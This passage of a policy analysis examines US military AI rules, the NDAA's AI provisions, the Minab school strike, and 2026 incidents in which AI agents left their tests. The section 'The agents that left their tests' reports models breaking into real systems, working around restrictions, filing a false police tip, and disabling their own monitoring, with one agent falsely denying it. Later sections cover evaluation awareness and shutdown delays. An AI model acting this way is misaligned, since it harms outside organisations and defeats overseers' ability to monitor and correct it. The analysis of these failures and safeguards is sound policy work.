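The memorandum is much more specific about vendors. Agencies must ensure that no company or adversary can block, disable, degrade or materially alter an AI system that troops depend on "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". An analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, links this clause directly to the Anthropic dispute, according to Fudan University in China.

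The clause's aim is reasonable, because troops who rely on a planning tool should not lose it mid-operation if a company's managers dislike the operation or a hacker steals their passwords. But the clause guards against sabotage and commercial pressure, which are different risks from brittleness and the pursuit of a wrong goal. It also forbids something that, according to Anthropic's unrebutted evidence, the company already could not do to the copies of Claude on Pentagon systems.

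The vendor clause could delay the correction of faults that a vendor discovers. Suppose a company learns that its model has been inflating its counts of enemy vehicles and has a corrected version ready. It must not install that version until the government knows about the fault and approves the change. If approval takes two weeks and the model produces 50 reports a day, commanders will receive 700 more misleading reports. The delay might still be justified, because a hurried correction can introduce new faults, but the agency would need its own staff to judge the problem and its own means of switching the model off in the meantime. Controllability requires both, so the clause makes it more important.

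A refusal that a model learned in training is a difficult case. The company cannot trigger it on demand, but the effect on the user may be the same as if it had. If officials treated every such refusal as a forbidden way to "prevent use", developers might remove some refusals that serve the chain of command, such as refusing orders from someone who has stolen an officer's account.

Companies have a strong incentive to comply. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) notes that agency heads must end contracts with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy. Waivers can last up to a year. The policy requires steerable systems, so in principle a company that repeatedly supplied models with wrong goals could also lose its contracts. But officials are more likely to notice a public refusal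 than a subtle flaw in a model.

### What it replaced and what it ordered

NSPM-11 rescinds the Biden administration's 2024 National Security Memorandum 25 and its associated guidance. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the American privacy group EPIC, says the new text only "pays lip service" to civil liberties. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) says the memorandum aims both to speed up adoption and to protect AI from foreign theft and manipulation.

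These accounts concern pace, rights and security. None of them shows that the new memorandum is weaker than the old one on the particular risk of AI pursuing the wrong goal, and its definition of steerability could make agencies pay more attention to it. The timing was a bigger practical risk, because the old guidance lapsed on 5 June and most of the replacements were not due for another 90 or 120 days. The Pentagon's own directive and manuals still applied in the meantime.

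| What NSPM-11 ordered | Due in 2026 | Relevance to the two failures |
|---|---|---|
| An update to Directive 3000.09 | 3 September | Could add a requirement to check an autonomous weapon's objective |
| A policy for governing AI in national security systems | 3 September | Could cover software that only recommends targets |
| A classified annex | 3 September | Unknown |
| A joint strategy for AI risk management | 3 October | Sets baseline security practices, so more likely to address attacks |
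| Standard methods for testing AI | 3 October | Could require tests of steerability |

The update to Directive 3000.09 is apparently still unpublished, and the public may never see some of the other documents. The annex is classified, and the memorandum allows officials to classify the testing methods or withhold them from publication. The lack of a published document is therefore weak evidence that an agency missed its deadline. Outsiders also may not be able to tell whether the new tests are designed to detect AI that pursues the wrong goal.

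## Congress's defence bills for 2026 and 2027

Congress sets defence policy and authorises most military spending through the yearly National Defense Authorization Act, as the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) explains. Members treat it as a bill that must pass, so they attach rules that might fail on their own, now including rules for AI.

President Trump signed the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026 into law on 18 December 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025). The act for 2027 was apparently still unfinished in early December 2026, so its provisions are only proposals.

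### Assessment, security and notice of waivers

*The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), counts nearly two dozen AI provisions in the 2026 act. Of these, Section 1533 is most likely to affect everyday testing. It requires the Pentagon to form a team, led by the Chief Digital and AI Officer, to write a standard framework for assessing AI models. The framework must cover performance standards, development records, testing procedures, ethical principles and security. The team must finish it by 1 June 2027, and the Pentagon must assess its major AI systems by 1 January 2028.

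Congress set no minimum level of performance. Basumallik and colleagues find this understandable, since standards written into law can quickly go out of date and are hard to change. But without a minimum, section 1533 could help with both failures or with only one. If the team scored reconnaissance software by the number of photographs taken rather than launchers found, version B, the invented drone that circles one launcher for points, would do as well as version A, whose only fault is that it sees badly in smoke. Every office in the department would then be using the same poor measure. A rule that each measure must match the mission would avoid this.

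The team must also decide how thoroughly to assess each model according to its "ultimate use case-based risk", a term the act does not define. This is sensible because a program that drafts letters needs less checking than one that recommends targets. But a model keeps what it learned in training when it is put to a new use. A model that has learned to cheat on hard tasks might pass a light check as an office assistant, and a targeting office might adopt it a year later. The team must also create a process for approving uses, which could catch this.

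The deadlines are slow relative to the pace of AI releases. If a supplier releases a new model every three months, it will release five between the act's signing and the framework deadline, and a total of eight by the assessment deadline. Defense Secretary Hegseth wants new models to reach users within 30 days of release, so most of those eight could be in use before a standard assessment is required.

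Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to write security standards that protect AI from insider threats, data poisoning and tampering, and to apply them to contractors. It must weigh the benefits against the drawback of "slowing down" AI development. A progress report to Congress was due on 16 June 2026. Section 1512, a companion provision, requires a security policy for all the department's AI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), that policy must also address jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions.

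These two provisions address sabotage and attacks that exploit brittleness. They could stop an enemy from planting a bad goal in version B's training data. But version B's actual goal came from the score its own developers wrote, without any sabotage, and those developers would have passed any security check.

Section 1061 concerns weapons that skip senior review because of an urgent military need. The Pentagon must notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of granting such a waiver, and the unclassified notice must give the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. This helps Congress supervise the Pentagon, but it addresses neither failure directly, because the notice need not include test results or known faults. Members would not learn from it whether the weapon works in smoke or what its developers rewarded in training, and they might not hear of the waiver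 until a month after troops began using the weapon.

### Between ordinary models and very advanced ones

Section 1535 gives responsibility for the most advanced AI to a different body, a new AI Futures Steering Committee co-chaired by the deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. By 31 January 2027 the committee must send Congress a policy for evaluating and governing advanced AI, including systems that approach or reach artificial general intelligence. It must also forecast how the technology will develop, analyse its effects on military operations and assess what adversaries are doing.

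The committee's strategy must include guardrails "to maintain appropriate human decision-making and prevent misuse". Both aims concern what people do. In Version B, the commander makes every decision and does not misuse the system, but still plans for 60 launchers when the drone has found only one. The committee could examine wrong goals under its broader duty to reduce risk, but that wording does not require it to.

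Basumallik and colleagues warn that the committee could become a formality. It has no staff or budget of its own and has to meet only once every three months, so it may hold just three or four meetings before its report is due. As of 30 June 2026, they had found no public sign that the Pentagon had set it up by the 1 April deadline, though the law does not require an announcement. The committee dissolves on 31 December 2027, one day before the deadline for assessing major systems, so it may never discuss the full results.

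Some systems could fall outside the scope of both bodies. The act requires assessments only of major systems, those with at least 500 users in the department each year, and it excludes systems used solely for research or testing. If 40 crews of three people fly version B, it has 120 users, too few to make it a major system, and it is nowhere near general intelligence. If officials also counted the 400 officers who read its reports, it would have 520 users and would need an assessment. The framework might apply to smaller systems too, but Basumallik and colleagues find the act unclear on this. They warn that the exclusions may exempt the AI with the highest stakes, since the Pentagon might give its most powerful systems to only a few people.

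The gap also affects brittle systems, because a recognition program with 50 users might never undergo a standard test in smoke. It is probably wider for systems that pursue the wrong goal. The Pentagon's testing manual already excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI, and its directive on autonomous weapons excludes unarmed drones. A small, unarmed system that learned by trial and error could fall outside the manual, the directive, the compulsory assessments and the committee's work, leaving only the Pentagon's general testing rules to cover it.

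| Section of the 2026 act | Main deadline | Failure it addresses | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1533, assessment framework | 1 June 2027 | Either, depending on the measures chosen | Small and research systems need no assessment |
| 1535, steering committee | 31 January 2027 | Either, though its stated guardrails concern human decisions and misuse | It writes policy and tests nothing |
| 1513, security standards | Progress report by 16 June 2026 | Sabotage and attacks on brittle systems | A bad goal may come from honest developers |
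| 1061, notice of waivers | 30 days after each waiver | Neither directly | The notice need not describe faults |

### Where the 2027 act stands

Congress had apparently not agreed on a 2027 defence act by early December 2026. MeriTalk reported that the House Armed Services Committee approved its version by 44 votes to 12 on 4 June. The full House passed the bill by only 216 to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*).

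The Senate has moved more slowly. Its Armed Services Committee finished a separate version on 10 June, but a vote to move towards debate failed on 14 July. LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026) records 50 senators in favour and 46 against, when 60 votes in favour were needed. Democrats' stated objection was to the handling of the war with Iran, not to AI, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026).

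In mid-October, the House and Senate still had separate versions of the 2027 defence bill, which *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared. A week later, *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (Center for American Progress, 2026) urged members to add AI safeguards. On 12 November, Democrats were still trying to remove a measure on technology cooperation with Israel, according to *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill* (Ioanes, 2026). The delay is not unusual, since the previous act became law a week before Christmas. But the two chambers have to negotiate a single text, and any of the AI provisions could change or be dropped.

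### What each committee wants to control

The Senate committee would write much of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons into law and add to it. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the main requirements. Operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene and stop it. The system must give them adequate monitoring data, record the data and logic behind its choice of targets, and have fail-safes that let people take manual control.

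Manual control helps most when an operator knows that something is wrong. Version A's operator would know this in smoke, but version B's operator probably would not realise that anything was wrong. The records would be more useful for version B, because anyone who checked them would see from the 60 sightings at the same coordinates that it was circling.

The committee would also make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for ensuring that these systems work against "adaptive adversaries" and are "sufficiently robust to minimize failures". This wording closely follows the directive's and mainly concerns brittleness. The office may struggle to do this work because, as the Arms Control Association notes, the latest Pentagon budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds, even though the 2026 act requires the Pentagon to request enough money for the office's legal duties.

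The House text is broader in one respect. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, which sets out its cyber subcommittee's proposals from May, would make the Pentagon update its policies on autonomous weapons and also cover AI used to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. That would include headquarters software that recommends targets, as well as version B whenever a commander used its count to plan a strike. It is less clear that the Senate committee's controls would apply to an unarmed drone.

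### Three ways to define an incident

Each chamber's draft would also have the Pentagon track AI failures. The Senate committee wants a repository of data on system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The House subcommittee proposed a programme to "report, track, analyze, and remediate" "covered" AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

The Senate's categories suit a person who knows that something went wrong but not why. Suppose a commander reads "60 sightings" and orders 60 missiles, but cancels the strike when a second drone finds only one launcher. Nothing broke and nobody was hurt, but it was a near miss, and an investigator would discover the circling. The near-miss category also works for version A. If a convoy is about to enter the valley and a scout spots a launcher that the drone missed, the officer who stops the convoy can report a near miss without knowing anything about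 the training data.

The House programme has two advantages of its own. It would start during development and testing, so engineers who saw version B circling on a test range could report it as an incident before any commander relied on the drone. It would also require the Pentagon to fix the faults it finds, whereas faults recorded in a repository can go uncorrected.

The section's weakness is the word "covered", which the House Armed Services Committee uses in its summary without explanation. The section is under the heading "Cybersecurity", and officials with a cybersecurity background might favour a definition like the one in the president's June memorandum, which, read narrowly, excludes version B.

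The word "vulnerabilities" could make up for some of this. An enemy who learned how version B behaves could park one decoy launcher at the mouth of the valley and leave the other 20 unguarded, because the drone would circle the decoy all day. The wrong goal is therefore a weakness an enemy can exploit, just like version A's trouble with smoke. A security team that asked how an enemy might waste the drone's time could find the fault without asking what the drone's developers had rewarded.

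Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat from New York, introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656) on 2 June 2026. The bill would put the main duty on suppliers and defines seven kinds of covered incident. Suppliers would have 72 hours to report theft, foreign interference, supply chain compromises, and tampering with data or software, and seven days to report serious vulnerabilities and "materially concerning model behavior". The seventh kind is any other incident for which the defence secretary considers prompt notice necessary.

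The bill comes closest to naming wrong goals in its list of concerning behaviour, which includes deception, evasion of safeguards and "unauthorized autonomous action". That last phrase fits the drone in Colonel Hamilton's story, which nobody authorised to attack its operator. It would also fit a military model that behaved like Hacker-Opus, the Anthropic research model that carried out simulated cyberattacks to raise its score. A model's attempt to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, counts as theft, so it has the shorter deadline.

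Version B does nothing unauthorised, because its operator sent it to the valley to photograph launchers and it photographs a launcher. The sightings are genuine, so "deceptive behavior" also fits poorly. A supplier would have to rely on the bill's closing phrase about "other behavior" that poses a significant risk to military operations. The wording therefore covers a wrong goal that leads a system to break a rule, but is much less certain to cover a wrong goal that the system can pursue within its permissions.

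The list covers brittleness less well. A model that misreads smoky photographs has not been stolen or tampered with, and a supplier could call the problem a known limitation. The bill addresses brittleness elsewhere, by requiring realistic tests before the Pentagon uses AI for purposes such as recommending targets. For those uses, it also requires a record of the "commander intent and mission parameters". A reviewer could compare that record with a system's training score, although the bill does not require this.

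Three further details would limit what suppliers report. The duty applies only to suppliers of "frontier" models, meaning large or general-purpose models that the defence secretary designates as significant for national security. Neither drone is likely to contain one. Suppliers would also have to discover the behaviour, which is difficult when they cannot see how the Pentagon uses their models. And they would have to report concerning behaviour only if it "was not previously disclosed to the Department". This avoids repeat reports, but the Pentagon would learn only that a behaviour exists, not how often it happens.

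Even the report's required contents mainly concern attacks. A supplier would have to describe the means of "compromise, exfiltration, manipulation, degradation, or misuse" and list which data or software someone had accessed or altered. It would not have to explain what goal the model was pursuing or what its training had rewarded, unless the defence secretary added those questions.

S. 4656 has not become law, and the Senate committee based its draft largely on a different bill, by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. According to the Arms Control Association, the committee also used substantial parts of a proposal by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Gillibrand's bill would ban most autonomous weapons, with exceptions such as supervised defences against sudden attacks. The committee largely accepts autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses"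 of the technology. A ban would limit the harm from both kinds of failure without anyone having to tell them apart, but it would also rule out weapons with neither fault.

### How many failures would each record show?

Suppose the army flies each drone 100 times in a year, 30 of them in smoke, and a survey team later counts the launchers on the ground. Version A does badly on its 30 flights in smoke, and Version B circles one launcher on all 100 of its flights. The number of entries in the official record would depend on the wording.

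| What the record counts | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| System failures, if this means that something stopped working properly | 30 | 0 |
| Unintended behaviour, judged by the training score | 30 | 0 |
| Unintended behaviour, judged by the commander's purpose | 30 | 100 |
| Vulnerabilities, with one entry for each weakness | 1 | 1 |
| S. 4656, with the drones as they are | 0 | 0 |
| S. 4656, if each drone used a frontier model | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |

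An official with a record of the first kind would conclude that version B was flawless and might buy more of them. With a record of the third kind, version B would look more than three times as bad as version A, even though the drones' behaviour was the same under either record. "Unintended behaviour" appears in the table twice because the phrase does not specify whose intention counts, and version B's total is either 0 or 100 depending on the answer.

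Congress could resolve most of this when it merges the two bills by combining the House programme's coverage of development and testing with the Senate committee's three categories, and by defining unintended behaviour by the purpose of the mission. It would also have to require an independent check of results, because the table assumes that a survey team visited the valley. Without such a check, an alarm for unfamiliar images might still flag version A's 30 smoky flights, but version B's total would probably stay at zero under any of these definitions.

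## The Minab school strike and the AI agents that entered real computer systems

Two sets of events in 2026 gave officials real failures to classify. On 28 February, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. From July onwards, several AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during tests. According to press reports, the school strike resulted mainly from old data and hurried checking, and targeting software repeated the error. The break-ins are closer to competent pursuit of the wrong goal, because the models did their tasks skilfully but went past limits that people had meant to set.

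### What happened in Minab

Counts of the dead vary. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, counts 156 civilians killed, 120 of them children. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian harm, counts at least 157 dead and 95 wounded. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

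The missiles were almost certainly American. ProPublica reports that the research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school, and no other party to the war is known to have Tomahawks. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that an initial military inquiry also found that American forces were probably responsible. President Trump blamed Iran at first, and on 24 June he still said "I don't think it was us". Airwars records that the United States had officially said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a neighbouring Iranian Revolutionary Guard base.

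The site's history suggests how the mistake arose. Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base in one compound, but by 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. Human Rights Watch (2026) cites a report that US Central Command, which ran the American campaign, worked out the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

People had several chances to correct the record. According to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised by The Decoder, an analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the note went unseen because the military's systems were not connected. Sources told CNN that a separate surveillance tool had picked up the changes but that its findings never reached the target database, which may be another account of the same lapse. They also said the target-development software contained repeated warnings to re-verify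 old intelligence, and that officials ignored these for "expediency".

The main AI system involved was the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes it as decision-support software that helped identify the most important targets and choose weapons for them. With its help, American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Such software usually falls outside Directive 3000.09.

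Bloomberg has published the most detailed account of what Maven did, based on people involved in the military's internal review. According to the summary in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven included it in its recommended targets. Some Central Command staff trusted these recommendations too much. Maven had cut the time needed to draw up target lists from hours to minutes, and specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes that a person made the final decision.

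Accounts conflict on the role of Anthropic's model Claude, which reportedly ran inside Maven. The Decoder says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* says that a chatbot apparently played no decisive part in choosing the target. The Next Web reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

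Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). That fits the published accounts if Maven only processed the record it received. But Palantir has an interest in denying fault, and outsiders cannot check its claim without the targeting records. The claim also leaves open whether Maven's display made an old record look as trustworthy as a new one.

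The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck, and a CNN report carried by KEYT says that investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April. An official explained the delay by saying that the failures went back years and involved several layers. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to hold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November. According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg said the report blames flawed intelligence, out-of-date imagery and over-reliance on AI. Until the Pentagon publishes the report, anonymous officials are the only source for those causes.

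### Brittle software or an old record?

The published evidence suggests a fault in data and human procedure. One way to check would be to correct the school's record and run the same software again. If Maven no longer recommended the site, the case would resemble that of a drone that marks a farm as a launcher site because it is using last year's map. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems largely performed as programmed, which is hard to reconcile with a headline about AI betraying the war.

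It would be reasonable to call the whole targeting process brittle, since it failed to keep up when the site changed. But the label "brittle AI" would mislead officials if it led them to retrain the software, because a retrained program would still read the old record. They would do better to connect the tool that detected the change to the database that held the old record, and to block a strike while a warning about old intelligence is unanswered.

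Software can also make such errors more frequent without making any mistakes of its own. A simple formula shows how:

wrong sites struck = targets × share of records out of date × share of errors that checkers miss

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 percent of records are out of date. Staff who prepare 100 targets slowly and miss 20 percent of the errors will strike 0.2 wrong sites on average, or one wrong site in every five such campaigns. If software helps them prepare 1,000 targets, and they miss 80 percent of the errors because they are rushed, they will strike eight. The larger list multiplies the harm by ten and the hurried checking by four. Faster software would not reduce the number of wrong strikes, but careful checking of all 1,000 targets would bring it down to two.

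Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, made a similar point to O'Connor. In his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors. The same type of error happened without AI in 1988, when the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Investigators blamed overwhelmed personnel.

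Goals are also worth examining. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, said that commanders mainly use these systems to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. By July the head of Central Command was reportedly telling Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, yet the war went on. Counting targets struck is a poor way to measure success, just as counting version B's sightings of a single launcher is. Here, though, it was people who used the poor measure. Nothing published shows that Palantir trained Maven to maximise the number of targets, or that Maven learned to favour doubtful ones.

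The Pentagon's investigators could separate these explanations with evidence that only the military and its contractors hold.

| Explanation | What would support it | What reporters have found |
|---|---|---|
| Old data | Maven drops the site once the record is correct | Several accounts of an outdated record |
| Hurried checking | Logs show warnings that staff dismissed or never opened | Anonymous sources describe ignored warnings |
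| Brittle software | Maven misread images or records that were accurate | Nothing so far |
| Wrong goal | Maven ranked doubtful sites too highly because its score rewarded long lists | Nothing so far |

More than one row could turn out to be true. Over-reliance on AI belongs mainly in the second row because it describes how far people trusted the software, although it sounds more like a fault in the technology than the other causes do.

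A United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, says the mission concluded that the United States intentionally targeted the school building, and rejected the idea that missiles meant for the base had gone astray. Outdated data could still explain the strike, because planners can aim at a building while wrongly believing that it belongs to the military. But the laws of war require attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, as Human Rights Watch notes, and the mission thought the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". The State Department said it did not consider the mission's report credible. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, argues that the mission could have said more to make its case convincing.

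### The agents that left their tests

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four incidents, which the company disclosed between 30 July and 9 September, in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described the setting as a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

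Meta also confirmed that one of its models had entered a real company's systems during a test, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026). Google confirmed that its model had done the same, and The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026) that it had entered three companies' systems. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

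The misconfiguration let Claude reach real systems, but it does not explain why the models carried on despite signs that the systems were real. Anthropic judged this behaviour to be misaligned. It found that the models had discounted the evidence and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

A model might carry on because it misjudges whether the system is real, or because it cares too little about the damage. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model values finishing the task at 10 points. It weighs this against the harm of breaking into a real system, multiplied by how likely it thinks it is that the system is real. A careful model counts the harm as 100 points and a reckless one counts it as 5.

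| | Thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the system is real | Knows that the system is real |
|---|---|---|
| Careful model | Expected harm 5: goes ahead | Expected harm 100: stops |
| Reckless model | Expected harm 0.25: goes ahead | Expected harm 5: goes ahead |

Both models break in when they think they are in a simulation, so the break-in alone is not enough to tell them apart. The careful model's problem is a form of brittleness, because its judgement works in ordinary tests but fails when a test turns out to be real. Better judgement would fix this problem, but it would not stop the reckless model, which would go ahead even with perfect judgement.

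Anthropic's finding is some evidence against the careful model. A careful model should raise its estimate that the system is real as it sees evidence of this, and stop once the estimate passes 10 percent. The Claude models explained such evidence away, and because this error let them finish the task, it may reflect a faulty objective. However, the four cases are all break-ins, so they exclude any test in which a model noticed that the system was real and stopped. We therefore can't tell from them how often the models made this mistake.

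Testers could learn more by building a safe replica of a real system, telling a model explicitly that the replica is real, and watching what it does. However, a model with evaluation awareness may recognise the replica as a test and ignore what the testers say. In these incidents, the models instead treated real systems as part of a test. That mistake would be more dangerous in a military exercise if an agent's commands could reach live equipment.

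Later disclosures make it more plausible that the agents were capably pursuing a task past its limits. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. A model that does this has usually recognised the restriction, so confusion about the setting is a weaker explanation. Such actions did not always require great skill, as Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders.

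OpenAI described two cases that are harder to blame on a badly built test. Its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken their own safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026). OpenAI suggested this might be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation. Even benign over-persistence is a form of excessive competence, because persistence is useful until it overrides something the user wanted to keep. A false denial is more worrying, although language models also misreport their actions by mistake.

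These incidents are better evidence than Colonel Hamilton's drone story because they happened in real systems. They are also much milder, with no reported deaths or serious physical damage, and Anthropic called the impact of the website cases minimal.

### What each response addressed

In July more than two dozen Democratic senators, led by Kirsten Gillibrand, called for an unclassified version of the Minab findings and a plan listing "specific corrective actions". A Pentagon official told Stewart and Ali that the investigation was ongoing. In October Representative Jason Crow asked Defense Secretary Hegseth for a release date and set a deadline of 26 October, but the findings were not published by then. The plan the senators requested would suit a failure of data and procedure, because it could cover how often the military updates its target database and who must answer a warning. Without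 the findings, Congress cannot tell whether the software also needs correcting.

Two further proposals would help whatever the Pentagon concludes. Lewis wants militaries to assess the effects of operations that involve AI, because otherwise they cannot tell whether their tools are making things better or worse. He also says they rarely ask suppliers for features that prevent civilian harm, and so do not get them. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendations. This is sound advice, but analysts need time to follow it. Bloomberg linked the absence of civilian-harm specialists to staff cuts, and training analysts to question recommendations would not restore those staff.

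The AI companies mostly responded to their incidents by containing their models. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that its frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. These measures suit a misconfigured test very well. They also limit the damage a reckless model can do during training, but they don't make it less reckless. Customers will eventually connect many of these models to the internet, so the companies still need to correct reckless behaviour before release.

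Australia's prime minister called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and Information Age reported in November that the government was planning a crackdown. A shorter reporting deadline would be useful whatever caused the breach, because a system's owner cannot look for damage until they know about it. Philadelphia's police also called Anthropic's two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable". But to learn why an agent broke in, Australian officials would need the agent's instructions, a record of its actions and some account of what its training had rewarded.

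The American government's broadest measure is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. The administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). On 3 December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

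Auditors could help with either failure, depending on what those standards require them to examine. An auditor who checked network connections could have found the misconfiguration behind Anthropic's four incidents. Finding a wrong goal would require access to training scores and to records of how models behave when a restriction blocks them. But the companies must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. They will also choose, and presumably pay, the people who inspect them.

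Anthropic had already tried a stronger arrangement in October, when it gave six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, access similar to that of employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto them, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). Such access would give an auditor a reasonable chance of seeing a model work around a restriction.

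The accord's December commitments would have done little to protect the school in Minab. Palantir is not among the six companies. Anthropic is, but an auditor inspecting its controls would have had no reason to look at the Defense Intelligence Agency's record of the school building.

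## Safeguards and tests that follow from each view of the risk

Officials often have to choose a safeguard before they know which failure they face, so it helps to know which safeguards work against both. The table applies eight common safeguards to the three hypothetical drones: version A, which sees badly in smoke; version B, which circles one launcher; and the truck-following drone.

| Safeguard | Against brittleness | Against a wrong goal | Where it fails |
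|---|---|---|---|
| More varied training data | Smoky photographs improve version A | Helps if it separates the two goals, as when trucks stand away from launchers | Leaves a faulty score in place |
| Adversarial testing | Finds weaknesses before an enemy does | Helps if testers also look for ways to score well without doing the job | Blocking old attacks may not stop new ones |
| Limits on area and time | Keep the system in conditions that testers have tried | Limit the damage | Version B does all its harm inside the valley |
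| Human approval | Catches mistakes that a person can see | Stops a strike if the weapon cannot fire without it | The person may have only the system's own report |
| Shutdown | Stops a system that someone has seen failing | Does the same, if the system cannot interfere | The order may come too late |
| Restricted access | Limits what a confused system can damage | Limits what a capable system can reach | Users want more access as the system improves |
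| Checks on training history | Show which conditions the training left out | Show what the developers rewarded | The truck-following drone's score was correct |
| Independent evaluators | Try conditions the developers overlooked | Can question the measure of success | They may adopt the developers' measure, or the model may recognise the test |

Limits on area and time, human approval, shutdown and restricted access can reduce the harm from either failure, but they don't fix the failure itself, so they have to keep working for as long as the system is in use. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) examines how such controls might stop working. It uses a hypothetical AI company that lets a coding agent change the company's software, with controls based mainly on what real developers have published.

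They found that a shutdown order could come too late even when every part of the system worked, if a warning sat in a queue or the company took too long to decide. They also questioned whether monitoring with a 30-minute delay could keep up with a fast agent. An agent that makes one change every ten seconds would make 180 changes in that time. OpenAI's newer system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order, but someone has to give the order first.

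Controls can also go out of date. When the company installs a new model, the alarms are still set for the old one. The Pentagon's target of fielding new models within 30 days of release could cause this mismatch several times a year. Over time, managers also grant exceptions, remove alarms that have never caught anything, and keep the same number of reviewers as the work grows. Each decision may be reasonable, but together they weaken all the controls at once. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and did not confirm that this happens in practice.

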